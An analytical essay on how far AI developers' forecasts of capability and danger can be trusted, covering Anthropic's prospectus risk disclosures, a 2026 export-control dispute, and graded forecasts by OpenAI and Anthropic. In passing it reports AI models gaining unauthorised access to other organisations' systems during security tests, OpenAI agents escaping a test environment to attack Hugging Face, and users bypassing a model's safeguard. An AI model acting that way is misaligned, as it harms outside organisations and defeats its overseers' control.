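Anthropic's leaders had spoken bluntly about danger before the company filed its prospectus. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, points out that Amodei had put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 per cent. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that "now the risks are clearly here" and called for binding regulation like that for cars, aeroplanes and drugs.

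The prospectus, as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), also says that concerns "have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers" that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning applies to systems that lack appropriate safeguards, and it emphasizes misuse and highly autonomous systems.

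Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that the company played down the danger of AI. He notes that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and mostly treats making AI do what people intend as an ordinary engineering problem. He thinks Anthropic wants credit for a great mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible.

The company's language about benefits supports his reading. Anthropic wrote "We believe" before predicting that AI will transform every sector of the economy and have a greater impact than electricity or the internet. On extinction, it reported that people had raised concerns, without saying whether it shared them. An investor who read only the prospectus would learn that some people at Anthropic worry about human extinction, but not that its chief executive had put the chance at 10 per cent or more.

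But the company doesn't sound like this throughout. It warned investors in its own voice that AI systems could take harmful actions "independently and at scale". It also forecast that its future models, like its most capable current ones, will have abilities that could help people develop chemical or biological weapons. It disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. These statements are more useful to an investor than a probability of extinction, because someone can check them against events. Mills writes that no company in modern history had gone to such existential extremes in a prospectus.

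The length of the warnings is a poor guide to their honesty. Anthropic's risk section has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus. But Quantinuum's has 50,400, even though it makes quantum computers, which are not expected to end humanity. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly list a wide range of risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Shareholders who lose money may sue over a risk the company left out, but they have little reason to sue over one it overstated. A company can therefore gain by naming every danger while saying as little as possible about how likely each one is.

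In the draft prospectus, Anthropic also wrote that it believes "the market will reward" reliable and secure AI, but that the returns on its safety investments are unclear, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). Both forecasts can be true if the rewards are real but hard to predict. A safety-minded customer or recruit would remember the first, while the second protects the company if the rewards never come. Anthropic didn't disclose in the draft how much it spends on safety research, though it had said earlier that this work used about 6 per cent of its AI research computing in a sample week in July.

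A document with legal force may also affect what a company tells everyone else. After Coxon resigned, Amodei publicly supported his concerns. Lansing argues that Amodei could hardly have denied them when a draft prospectus already on file confirmed them. Amodei had been warning about AI for years, so he may well have said the same without the prospectus. Still, a statement to investors could deter a developer from misleading the public, since a denial in September would have contradicted a filing that everyone could read in October.

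Business school dean Bhaskar Chakravorti points out in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (2026) that the prospectus counts only harms that could cost Anthropic money. A regulator or member of the public who treats it as a general forecast of danger would miss harms that fall on other people without costing the company anything.

### When a warning reaches another audience

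In a passage that Lansing quotes, Anthropic told investors that regulators had already used its disclosures about AI's dangers as a basis for closer scrutiny, and could hold it to stricter requirements than less transparent rivals. It also warned that opponents in court might use its public statements about AI risk against it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, adds that the company feared investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in government contracts because of its public positions. It still expected to keep taking such positions.

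These passages show what Anthropic believed, or at least what its lawyers thought it should say. The largest test came in June 2026, when the US government restricted Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had previously warned about the hacking abilities of its Mythos model and held it back from wide release. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a public version with what it described as cybersecurity safeguards. Three days later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

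The government gave grounds other than the warnings, so the order isn't clear evidence that they backfired. In the letter, Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia would obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies a second legal basis, a power to control emerging technologies essential to national security. The government didn't publish the order or its reasons at first, as Just Security noted, so the public learned of them from Anthropic and journalists who had seen the letter.

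According to Anthropic, officials were worried that users could bypass a safeguard in Fable 5 and have it look for software vulnerabilities. The company replied that the bypass had revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. Mayer Brown says the order reportedly followed a complaint to senior officials by another American company. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, told Congress in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. According to S&P Global (2026), he declined to confirm or deny a report that the head of Amazon had raised concerns with the White House.

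None of these accounts mentions Anthropic's warnings as a reason. The warnings may still have mattered, because officials who had read for months that a model was dangerously good at hacking had more reason to fear a broken safeguard. But the abilities were real whether or not Anthropic talked about them, and the government could test the models itself. Separating the two effects would require a comparison with a similar developer that had an equally capable model but gave no warnings.

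The closest comparison is OpenAI, which the government asked later in June to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, as DW reported. This suggests that officials were concerned about powerful models in general, not just about the company that had warned the most. But the two cases differ, since OpenAI received a request before its launch and Anthropic received an order after launching.

Politics is another possible explanation for the June order. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. In August a federal district court ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic, though an appeals panel upheld the blacklisting in September. That dispute was about military use of Claude, not forecasts, and it doesn't prove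 that the June order was also retaliation. A person close to Anthropic said the government had tested and approved Fable 5 before its release, which makes the sudden change harder to explain.

The government withdrew the controls on 30 June. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick referred to an evaluation of the diversion risks that the models "now presented". Before then, Anthropic and its customers had lost access to the company's best products for more than two weeks, and one customer with employees in Canada had sued the government.

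Anthropic had told the public that its models' hacking abilities were a serious concern, but during the dispute it had reason to tell officials that the danger was small. The two claims are compatible, because the public one was about what Mythos could do and the one to officials was about what a particular bypass of Fable's safeguards had revealed. Still, the change of emphasis fits the pattern in the table for a company that wants permission to sell a model.

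Anthropic also discussed export controls in its 2025 submission to the White House, asking for stronger controls on chips and restrictions on exporting certain model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It had not asked the government to treat remote use of a model as an export, a step Mayer Brown describes as new, but it had encouraged officials to think of AI models as something to control.

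### The title of "AI 2027"

A forecaster may want to influence an audience without having anything to sell. In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become far more capable than people by the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had left OpenAI in 2024. He and his colleagues hoped the scenario would help people prepare, and it reached a large audience.

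Critics objected that the date in the title of AI 2027 was earlier than its authors expected. Kokotajlo's median for AGI, the date by which he thought it was as likely as not to have arrived, was 2028 at the time of publication, and others on the team had later medians. The team replied that 2027 had been their most likely single year, and they later added a note to the scenario's website saying this and that their medians were somewhat longer.

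A forecaster can hold both views without contradiction. Suppose someone gives AGI a 6 per cent chance of arriving in 2026, 20 per cent in 2027, 16 per cent in 2028, 12 per cent in 2029 and a smaller chance in each later year. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2027 is only 26 per cent, and the median is 2029. In forecasts of new technology, the median often falls later than the most likely year, because the technology can't arrive before today but might take decades.

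The reply therefore answers the charge that the title was false, but it doesn't fully answer the charge that it was misleading, because many people will see "2027" and never read a note about medians. A scenario told month by month needs a date, and the most likely year is a reasonable choice. But the scenario could have included its authors' median beside the title from the start.

### Are short timelines hype?

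Some critics argue that industry forecasts of AGI within a few years are mainly a way to raise money and influence policy. *AGI Hype*, an essay on an online forum, compares rules aimed at today's AI with rules aimed at AGI. If AGI arrives, the effect of either on the industry is unclear. If it doesn't, rules aimed at today's AI would limit the industry's power, while rules aimed at AGI would leave it free to make money from ordinary products. A developer would therefore prefer lawmakers to concentrate on AGI, whether or not it believes AGI is coming.

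The essay also accuses the industry of loosening its definition of AGI. OpenAI's founding charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The essay quotes a later OpenAI statement that describes systems with "performance levels comparable to humans" across many tasks. A looser definition makes a forecast of "AGI by 2030" easier to meet. To counter the industry's confidence, the essay cites a 2025 survey of AI researchers in which 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. That question was about one method, not about dates, and answers from early 2025 are weak evidence of what researchers thought after seeing the models of 2026.

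The weakest step is the assumption that worries about advanced AI don't affect ordinary products. In June 2026 they led the government to restrict two models that Anthropic was already selling. Anthropic also told investors that the regulation it advocates could slow its growth. Some evidence points the other way, though. Lansing reports that a bill the company has promoted privately in Congress would let the government block a model if there were an imminent risk of it killing more than 50 people, and concludes that Anthropic wants to keep control of regulation. A developer could sincerely want rules and still prefer ones that rarely apply to it.

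One reader commented on the essay that even if AGI forecasts mostly serve as hype, and dishonest people have an incentive to make them, that doesn't change the reader's own prediction that AGI is near. The essay largely accepts this point. It takes no position on when AGI will arrive and admits that nobody can present evidence of what industry leaders really intend. It asks lawmakers to weigh research from across the field instead of relying on what the industry tells them.

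A developer's wish to raise money can make its forecasts less informative, but doesn't by itself make them evidence for the opposite. Suppose a lawmaker thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that AGI will arrive by 2030, and then hears a developer forecast that it will. If the developer would make that forecast 90 per cent of the time whether or not it was true, the lawmaker has learned nothing and should stay at 30 per cent. If the developer would make it 90 per cent of the time when it was true and 60 per cent of the time when it was false, the lawmaker should move to 39 per cent. The lawmaker should drop below 30 per cent only if the developer is more likely to make the forecast when it is false than when it is true.

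The same reasoning applies to warnings about danger. Coxon gave up his job before he warned the public, so his warning is harder to dismiss as marketing than an executive's. It could still be wrong. People who work on safety may have joined because they were already worried, and leaving a company in protest is evidence that someone is sincere but doesn't show that they are good at forecasting.

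## How have AI developers' projections turned out?

Whatever a developer's motives, checking the accuracy of its forecast means comparing it with what happened by the deadline. Most forecasts by AI developers don't allow this, because they lack a date or describe the event so loosely that almost any outcome would fit. Three are specific enough to check: OpenAI's forecast of an automated research intern, a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive about computer code, and Anthropic's official forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027.

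### OpenAI's research intern

In the livestream *Sam, Jakub, and Wojciech on the future of OpenAI with audience Q&A* (28 October 2025), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company was planning for AI "research interns that can meaningfully accelerate our researchers" by September 2026. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "plausible" and said that OpenAI had missed goals "miserably before". He repeated the plan the next day in a post reproduced in Kellogg's *automated research* (2025). He called it an internal goal, said the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs (the chips that run AI models), and warned, "We may totally fail at this goal".

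On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that "according to our measurements" it had reached its goal of building a research intern. It defines this as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks" under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

OpenAI had set the month and the name in October 2025, but not this definition. Part of the definition appeared in March 2026, six months before the deadline, when Pachocki described the intern in an interview as a system for tasks "that would take a person a few days", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*. OpenAI hadn't said what share of such tasks the system must complete, how much help it could have, or who would judge. In September, it also didn't say whether the intern ran on hundreds of thousands of GPUs. On whether its researchers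 were working faster, it offered several indirect measures and said they matched an impression many of its staff already had.

The best-known of these measures is the ratio of agent-workdays to human workdays, which had reached 3.1 in OpenAI's research organisation by mid-August. An agent-workday is eight hours of an AI agent running. A researcher who leaves four agents running for a little over six hours has used 3.1 agent-workdays, whether or not the agents produce anything useful. But Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported the figure as more than three days of "research output". The ratio had been below one until June, so OpenAI's researchers were using agents much more, but it doesn't measure how much useful work the agents did.

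Other evidence in the post is closer to the definition. OpenAI had an AI system judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and success rates generally rose between January and July. But over six months, humans had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Human interns need help too, so this doesn't contradict the claim. Still, these tasks are much shorter than a few days, and OpenAI says agents need more steering as tasks become more complex. Planning what to research made up a tiny part of the agents' work.

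OpenAI has probably built something that deserves the name "research intern". In July 2026 Noam Brown, one of its senior researchers, told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. Brown works for OpenAI, but he was describing a choice that he and his colleagues face every day. The goal was also fairly ambitious. Pachocki said on the livestream that models could then do tasks that take people about five hours. If "a few days" means three eight-hour days, OpenAI was planning for the length of these tasks to increase nearly fivefold in eleven months.

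Even so, the success deserves only modest credit as a forecast. OpenAI chose the target, completed the definition later and measured the result itself, which gave it several ways to succeed. Altman had also said both that the goal was plausible and that OpenAI might totally fail, so neither outcome could have proved him wrong.

The company's other goal, a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, is still open, and its definition isn't settled. Altman said the aim was to have one by then "and define what that means", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. On the livestream, Pachocki described a system that could deliver larger research projects on its own. By March 2026 he was describing a group of agents that could tackle problems in mathematics, physics, biology and politics. In September OpenAI wrote of a researcher that works under human supervision to advance deep learning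 and alignment (making AI systems do what people intend). A system that does good machine-learning research in 2028 but can't do biology would meet only some of these descriptions.

### Ninety per cent of the code

Dario Amodei of Anthropic made his forecast about code on 10 March 2025, while answering a question about jobs at the Council on Foreign Relations. He described a world where "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He added that in twelve months AI "may be" writing essentially all of it (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025).

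The 90 per cent forecast therefore had to come true between 10 June and 10 September 2025. Its scope is much less clear. "The code" could mean all the code in the world or only the code at companies like Anthropic. It could include everything an AI system generates, or only what engineers merge into a shared codebase. *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (Fore, 2025) took it to mean 90 per cent of all the code produced. A photo caption in the same article also left out Amodei's "may" and described him as forecasting that AI would write all code within a year.

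In October 2025, a month after the deadline, Amodei told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90 per cent of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said this was true on many teams, but "not uniformly".

In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research checked this claim using public statements and private conversations with Anthropic employees. He estimated that AI was writing about half of the code that Anthropic merged, and about 90 per cent on a minority of teams. If he included scripts that engineers run once and throw away, the share for the whole company was probably closer to 90 per cent than 50. He didn't think most people would count those scripts.

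Anthropic's own later figures support him. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged as of May 2026. In October 2026 the company disclosed in its prospectus that Claude had written over 90 per cent of its code contributions in September, the figure behind the headline of LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). If the share was still below 90 per cent in May, as "more than 80 per cent" suggests, Anthropic reached the mark between eight months and a year after Amodei's latest date. ("Merged code" and "code contributions" may not be quite the same measure, so the exact month is uncertain.)

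An individual engineer could reach that point much sooner. Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, said in January 2026 that AI had written all of his code for more than two months (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*). His experience is weak evidence of the average at Anthropic, which is itself a poor guide to the average elsewhere because Anthropic's engineers have unusually good access to the tools and strong reasons to use them.

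On the wider reading, the forecast missed by far more. In autumn 2025 The Information asked Claude to grade it, and Claude gave it an F. Claude estimated from industry surveys that AI had written about 40 per cent of all code, and only 20 to 25 per cent of the code that companies put into use. A chatbot's reading of surveys is weak evidence, but the estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of two or more for the forecast to be right.

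Readers who thought Amodei's forecast was about Anthropic should conclude that he was right about the direction but up to a year too early. Dismissing the forecast as hype would also have been badly wrong, because AI's share of the company's code rose from a low single-digit percentage in early 2025. Those who thought he meant all programmers learned that a developer's statement may describe only its own company.

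Greenblatt guessed that 90 per cent would take 9 to 15 months, or between December 2025 and June 2026. Judging by the May figure, even he may have expected it slightly too soon. He reckoned he had earned a little over one bit of credit against Amodei. One bit means that he gave the actual outcome twice the probability Amodei did. A reader who had trusted them equally should therefore now favour Greenblatt by about two to one, though one more forecast could reverse that.

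Greenblatt was more worried that Amodei had called the forecast true and never clearly withdrawn the claim. He pointed out that Amodei benefits when people think his forecasts come true and AI is progressing quickly. But Greenblatt trusts the specific figures in Anthropic's system cards, the technical reports it publishes with its models, because more people at the company would catch a falsehood.

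### Powerful AI by early 2027

Anthropic's most ambitious forecast is that powerful AI will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, also by Greenblatt, tries to make this forecast testable. He takes powerful AI to mean systems that can, with little or no human help, carry out AI research, do the remote part of research in most scientific fields, and do the vast majority of office jobs that people can do remotely. If AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, he would call the forecast clearly false.

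Anthropic never stated a probability, and its wording varied, so Greenblatt assumes about 50 per cent. In the same month as Anthropic's official forecast, Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that he was 70 or 80 per cent confident that models would match Nobel Prize winners across many fields in "two years, three years, maybe four years". Four years from then would be March 2029. A 75 per cent chance by that date is compatible with a chance well below 50 per cent by early 2027, so Amodei may have been less confident of the early date than Anthropic's statements suggested.

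In autumn 2025, Greenblatt put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6 per cent. He based this mainly on the length of the software tasks that AI systems could complete. If the trend continued, systems at the end of 2026 would complete 16-hour benchmark tasks about half the time, which he thought was far short of what was needed to automate an AI company's research.

To avoid waiting until 2027, he worked out what would have to happen before then. He compressed the timetable of the *AI 2027* scenario to 60 per cent of its length, so that powerful AI arrived in March 2027. Anthropic never endorsed these milestones.

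| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | What AI can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | 1.3 times | Starting point |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Usually completes tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Usually completes tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Usually completes tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | Much faster than people | Does virtually all research engineering |
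| February 2027 | – | Does virtually all AI research |
| March 2027 | – | Powerful AI |

He himself expected much less for early 2027. He thought AI might make research engineers about twice as fast and would succeed more often than not at tasks that take a full working day.

By late 2026 AI was probably ahead of Greenblatt's expectation and behind Anthropic's timetable. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, used the growth in Anthropic's code output to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's researchers. One version of the calculation, which assumes that AI helps more with unimportant code than important code, gives a factor of 2.33 to 2.66 in July 2026. On this estimate, the researchers had already passed the speed-up that Greenblatt expected for early 2027 but hadn't quite reached the June milestone.

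The estimate could easily be too high. METR notes that AI may use twice as many lines as a person to do the same job, and that researchers may produce code of little value because AI makes writing it so easy. Anthropic had said in the system card for its Mythos model that AI's effect on the company's research and development as a whole was "well short of" a doubling. That doesn't contradict METR's figure, because code is only one part of research, and engineers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for experiments to finish.

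The September milestone looks more clearly missed. It requires AI to complete, most of the time and without help, tasks that would take an engineer many months. In OpenAI's figures for the first seven months of the year, people intervened in over half of the successful tasks that were only four to eight hours long. Greenblatt's milestone also concerns randomly chosen tasks, whereas OpenAI's researchers chose which tasks to give to agents and presumably kept back many that agents couldn't do. The figures come from a rival of Anthropic's and end in July, but Anthropic would have to be very far ahead of OpenAI to have met the milestone.

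Anthropic also hadn't automated its research when it filed its prospectus in October, five months before the end of Greenblatt's timetable. In Mowshowitz's reading, "closing the loop", or having AI build its own successors, was still the company's core business plan, and the company expected to lose to rivals if it didn't achieve this.

Even so, part of Anthropic's description has come true. Amodei's examples of powerful AI included proving unsolved mathematical theorems, and AI systems did this repeatedly in 2026. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* repeats his original definition, so the company hasn't made its forecast easier to meet. The rest could still come true by the spring, but only with an unexpected breakthrough.

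If powerful AI does not arrive by the projected date, that would be only weak evidence for Greenblatt's view over Anthropic's. If Anthropic meant a 50 per cent chance, a miss is about 1.9 times as likely on Greenblatt's view as on Anthropic's (0.94 divided by 0.50). Arrival by that date would be stronger evidence for Anthropic's view, because it is about eight times as likely on that view as on Greenblatt's (0.50 divided by 0.06). Greenblatt has therefore taken the greater risk with his reputation, although he expects to be right.

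In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said that AI had progressed about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there". That may be a fair description of his record over a decade, but the official forecast covers only a few months, and a two-year margin would extend it to 2029.

### Forecasters with less to gain

These dates might be early because developers benefit from early dates, or because the future of AI is hard to predict. Comparing them with forecasts from people who have less to gain helps separate the two explanations.

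Epoch AI, a research institute, reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so the respondents had opinions to defend, though most weren't selling a product.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
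| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems; 1 is the level of human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
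| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. Public concern about technology was less than a third of what they forecast. Although they expected fast progress, they underestimated revenue, which was nearly double their forecast. Some of that error came from the survey, which gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But Epoch AI calculates that even a forecaster who started from the true figure and expected revenue to triple would have been too low, at $19.2 billion.

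Forecasters without a company to promote don't consistently predict too much progress or too little. Automatically marking down a developer's forecasts can be a mistake, as revenue growth shows. If an AI company had told investors at the end of 2024 that the industry's revenue would nearly quintuple in a year, it would have been about right, though many would have taken the forecast for a sales pitch.

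The *State of AI Report*, an annual review from an investment firm that backs AI start-ups, has a longer record. Every year it makes about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and a year later it grades them in public. By its own count, 33 of the 69 predictions it made between 2018 and 2025 came true, 13 were partly right and 23 were wrong. That is a success rate of 48 per cent, or 57 per cent if a partly correct prediction counts as half a success and 67 per cent if it counts as a full one. The report's writers grade their own predictions, but they keep the original wording and publish a reason for every verdict.

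A hit rate of about half isn't necessarily poor. The writers choose unlikely events, such as a particular takeover collapsing, because predictions that nothing unusual will happen would usually be right but useless. They don't attach probabilities to their forecasts, so nobody can check their calibration.

Their mistakes resemble Amodei's. They attribute them to timing more often than to direction. In 2023 they predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model. They marked the prediction wrong a year later, but it has since come true. They were right more often about what AI companies would do (75 per cent, with half credit) than about investment or geopolitics (38 per cent each). Forecasting the right event too early is therefore a common mistake even among people who gain much less from it than a developer does, so Amodei's error on code isn't good evidence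 that he shaded his forecast.

Ideally, developers and outsiders would answer the same questions. Amodei and Greenblatt came close to doing so in their forecasts about code, and Greenblatt, the outsider, did better. But developers know things that outsiders don't, including how their unreleased models perform. When a developer forecasts its own products, this knowledge may improve the forecast more than the company's interests distort it.

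### Do developers walk their forecasts down?

Public companies tend to let analysts' forecasts start too high and then lower expectations in time to beat them. An AI developer could do the same with dates by announcing an early one to attract attention and postponing it before it arrives.

| Forecast | Made | Deadline | Changes before the deadline | Result by early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
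| OpenAI: automated research intern | October 2025 | September 2026 | Same date, with more of the definition added in March 2026 | Reached, by OpenAI's own measurements |
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of the code | March 2025 | June to September 2025 | None, though he later applied it to Anthropic and some partners | At least eight months late at Anthropic, missed for code in general |
| Anthropic: powerful AI | March 2025 | Early 2027 | None official, though Amodei allows a year or two either way | Open, and behind Greenblatt's milestones |

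None of the three fits that pattern. The companies kept their dates and afterwards adjusted or explained what the event meant. A company reporting its earnings has much less freedom to do this, because accounting rules and auditors limit what it can call profit. AI developers have no such rules for what counts as an intern, and no analysts publish a consensus forecast for them to beat.

OpenAI's forecast resembles cautious guidance in one respect, which is Altman's warning that the company might totally fail. Pachocki, however, said on the livestream that he believed the intern was "actually quite close". Altman was lowering expectations if OpenAI's leaders privately thought success was very likely, and being candid if they thought it was an even chance. Only their internal estimates from October 2025 could show which.

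The reverse pattern would be a developer that starts cautious and becomes bolder. Demis Hassabis moved slightly in that direction when he said AGI might come in 2029. But he gave a technical reason, and many people without his stake in AI also moved their dates earlier as AI improved.

*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a larger collection from AI Forecast Ledger, shows a worse record for developers but does not explain it. It tracks 11 well-known predictions, five of which had been settled by September 2026. The one that came true was AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's forecast that an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Three of the four failures were by heads of AI developers: Amodei on code, Altman on AI agents joining the workforce in 2025, and Elon Musk on AI becoming smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The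 fourth was computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 claim that AI would make radiologists unnecessary within five years.

Counting OpenAI's intern forecast, one of the four forecasts by heads of developers has succeeded. If each had a 50 per cent chance, at most one would succeed 31 per cent of the time by chance. The AI Forecast Ledger also picks the most prominent predictions, which tend to be extreme and would often fail even if everyone who made them was sincere. The four forecasts are not independent either, because slower progress in AI would make them all late. Detecting moderate exaggeration takes dozens of independent forecasts, and no developer has made nearly that many with clear dates and conditions.

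The record also leaves out developers that never named a date. According to Greenblatt, Anthropic was the only AI company with an official date for anything like AGI. A developer that says only that AI will "transform everything" cannot miss a deadline, so a table of missed forecasts is unfair to companies that risked naming one. Greenblatt criticises Anthropic's forecasts, but he worries that criticism will discourage companies from making forecasts that people can check, and he wants to praise executives who make clear short-term ones.

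### Forecasts of danger

Developers also forecast how dangerous their models will be, and some of these forecasts are easier to grade than the ones about capability. OpenAI's safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, sort dangerous abilities into levels. During 2025 the company warned that its coming models would reach the "High" level in biology. Under the version of the rules used in the survey of 421 forecasters, a model reached "High" for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons if it could help an expert develop a new kind of threat, or help someone with basic training, such as an introductory university biology course, create a threat.

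Epoch AI judged that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model seemed to have met the second condition, and counted the question as a yes for 2025. OpenAI's warning was therefore correct. The forecasters, answering about a year ahead, had given this only a 30 per cent chance. OpenAI started later and could test its own unreleased models, so it should have done better than the forecasters.

Some of the forecasters had tried to allow for the company's motives. They thought OpenAI would be reluctant to report a higher level of danger, which brings more restrictions, but the company reported it anyway. Forecasters made the same mistake about Cybench, expecting developers to withhold high hacking scores. Correcting for a bias that isn't there makes a forecast worse, just as subtracting 0.10 from an honest company's forecast would.

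Two other risk levels also rose in 2025, as most forecasters had expected. They gave a 60 per cent chance for cybersecurity and 65 per cent for model autonomy, a model's ability to act and improve itself without people. Together with the 30 per cent for weapons, these forecasts have a Brier score of about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50 per cent every time. Numerical forecasts can at least be scored this way, though three questions are far too few to judge anyone by.

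Grading was possible because OpenAI described the threshold in advance, used a few distinct levels, and announced which one a model had reached. All three conditions depend on the company. The survey also asked whether the danger from AI persuasion would rise to "High", and the median forecast was 40 per cent. That forecast can no longer be graded, because OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025.

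The company also decides how much evidence is enough. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have "critical" hacking abilities, the level above "High", and immediately restricted where staff could run it. Kahn reports that Astra later became the first model OpenAI rated "critical". Acting early is sensible for safety, but it can make forecasts harder to grade. In March 2025 Amodei said that Anthropic's models might reach ASL-3, the company's threshold for dangerous help with weapons, that year. Two months later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, while saying that it hadn't established that the model needed them. Amodei's forecast was right if applying the protections counts as reaching the threshold, but unproven as a claim about the model's abilities.

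These forecasts cover what a model can do, and none of them estimates how likely the model is to cause harm. A model might be able to help thousands of people build a weapon even if none of them ever tries to build one.

Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had rated the risk of unsafe, high-stakes behaviour from its new Claude Mythos 5.2 model as low. This rating would be hard to confirm. Suppose one analyst thinks the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster in a year, and another thinks the chance is 1 in 100. They would put the chance of a year without a disaster at 99.9 and 99 per cent respectively. Someone who initially trusted them equally would need about 330 disaster-free years to favour the lower estimate by 20 to 1, or 33 years if they watched ten such models. A disaster would favour the higher estimate by 10 to 1, but that evidence would come too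 late for the forecast to be useful.

Describing a small risk as "low" makes the forecast even harder to check, because two analysts with very different estimates might both use the word. A proper scoring rule doesn't help much either, since it rewards the more accurate probability only on average, and it would take many forecasts, including enough disasters, for the difference to show. Investors can punish a company for missing its earnings forecast by five cents, but a developer that understates a small risk by a factor of ten will almost certainly appear to be right for as long as anyone tracks its forecasts.

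Warnings are hard to check because a good one may prevent the event it predicts. This effect, called performativity, can hide even a large error. Suppose a developer says that without new safeguards there is a 20 per cent chance that criminals will use its model for a serious attack within a year. It then adds safeguards that remove nine tenths of the risk. If the warning was right, the remaining risk is 2 per cent, and the chance of a year without an attack is 98 per cent. If the developer exaggerated the original risk tenfold, the remaining risk is 0.2 per cent, and the chance of a year without an attack is 99.8 per cent. Because the two chances are so close, a year without an attack is almost no evidence that the warning was hype. It doesn't prove that the safeguards worked, either.

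Some warnings are too vague to check, even if nobody acts on them. In September 2026, Pachocki wrote that the risks of AI "are unfortunately going to grow from here", as Kahn reported, but he didn't say by when or by how much. He also said he expected voluntary slowdowns to become common, which is easier to check because outsiders can count how many developers announce one.

Smaller failures happen often enough to provide some evidence. In the summer of 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its training and tightened its security. An incident like this can prove a developer wrong if the developer had said its test environments were secure, but it can't show whether the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000.

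## What would make these forecasts more trustworthy?

Outcomes are usually too late and too few to reveal whether a developer slanted a forecast. A company or regulator that wants better evidence can try to change the forecaster's motive, make slanting easier to detect, give outsiders something they can verify, or control which audience hears what. Most remedies do only one or two of these.

### Writing down the private forecast first

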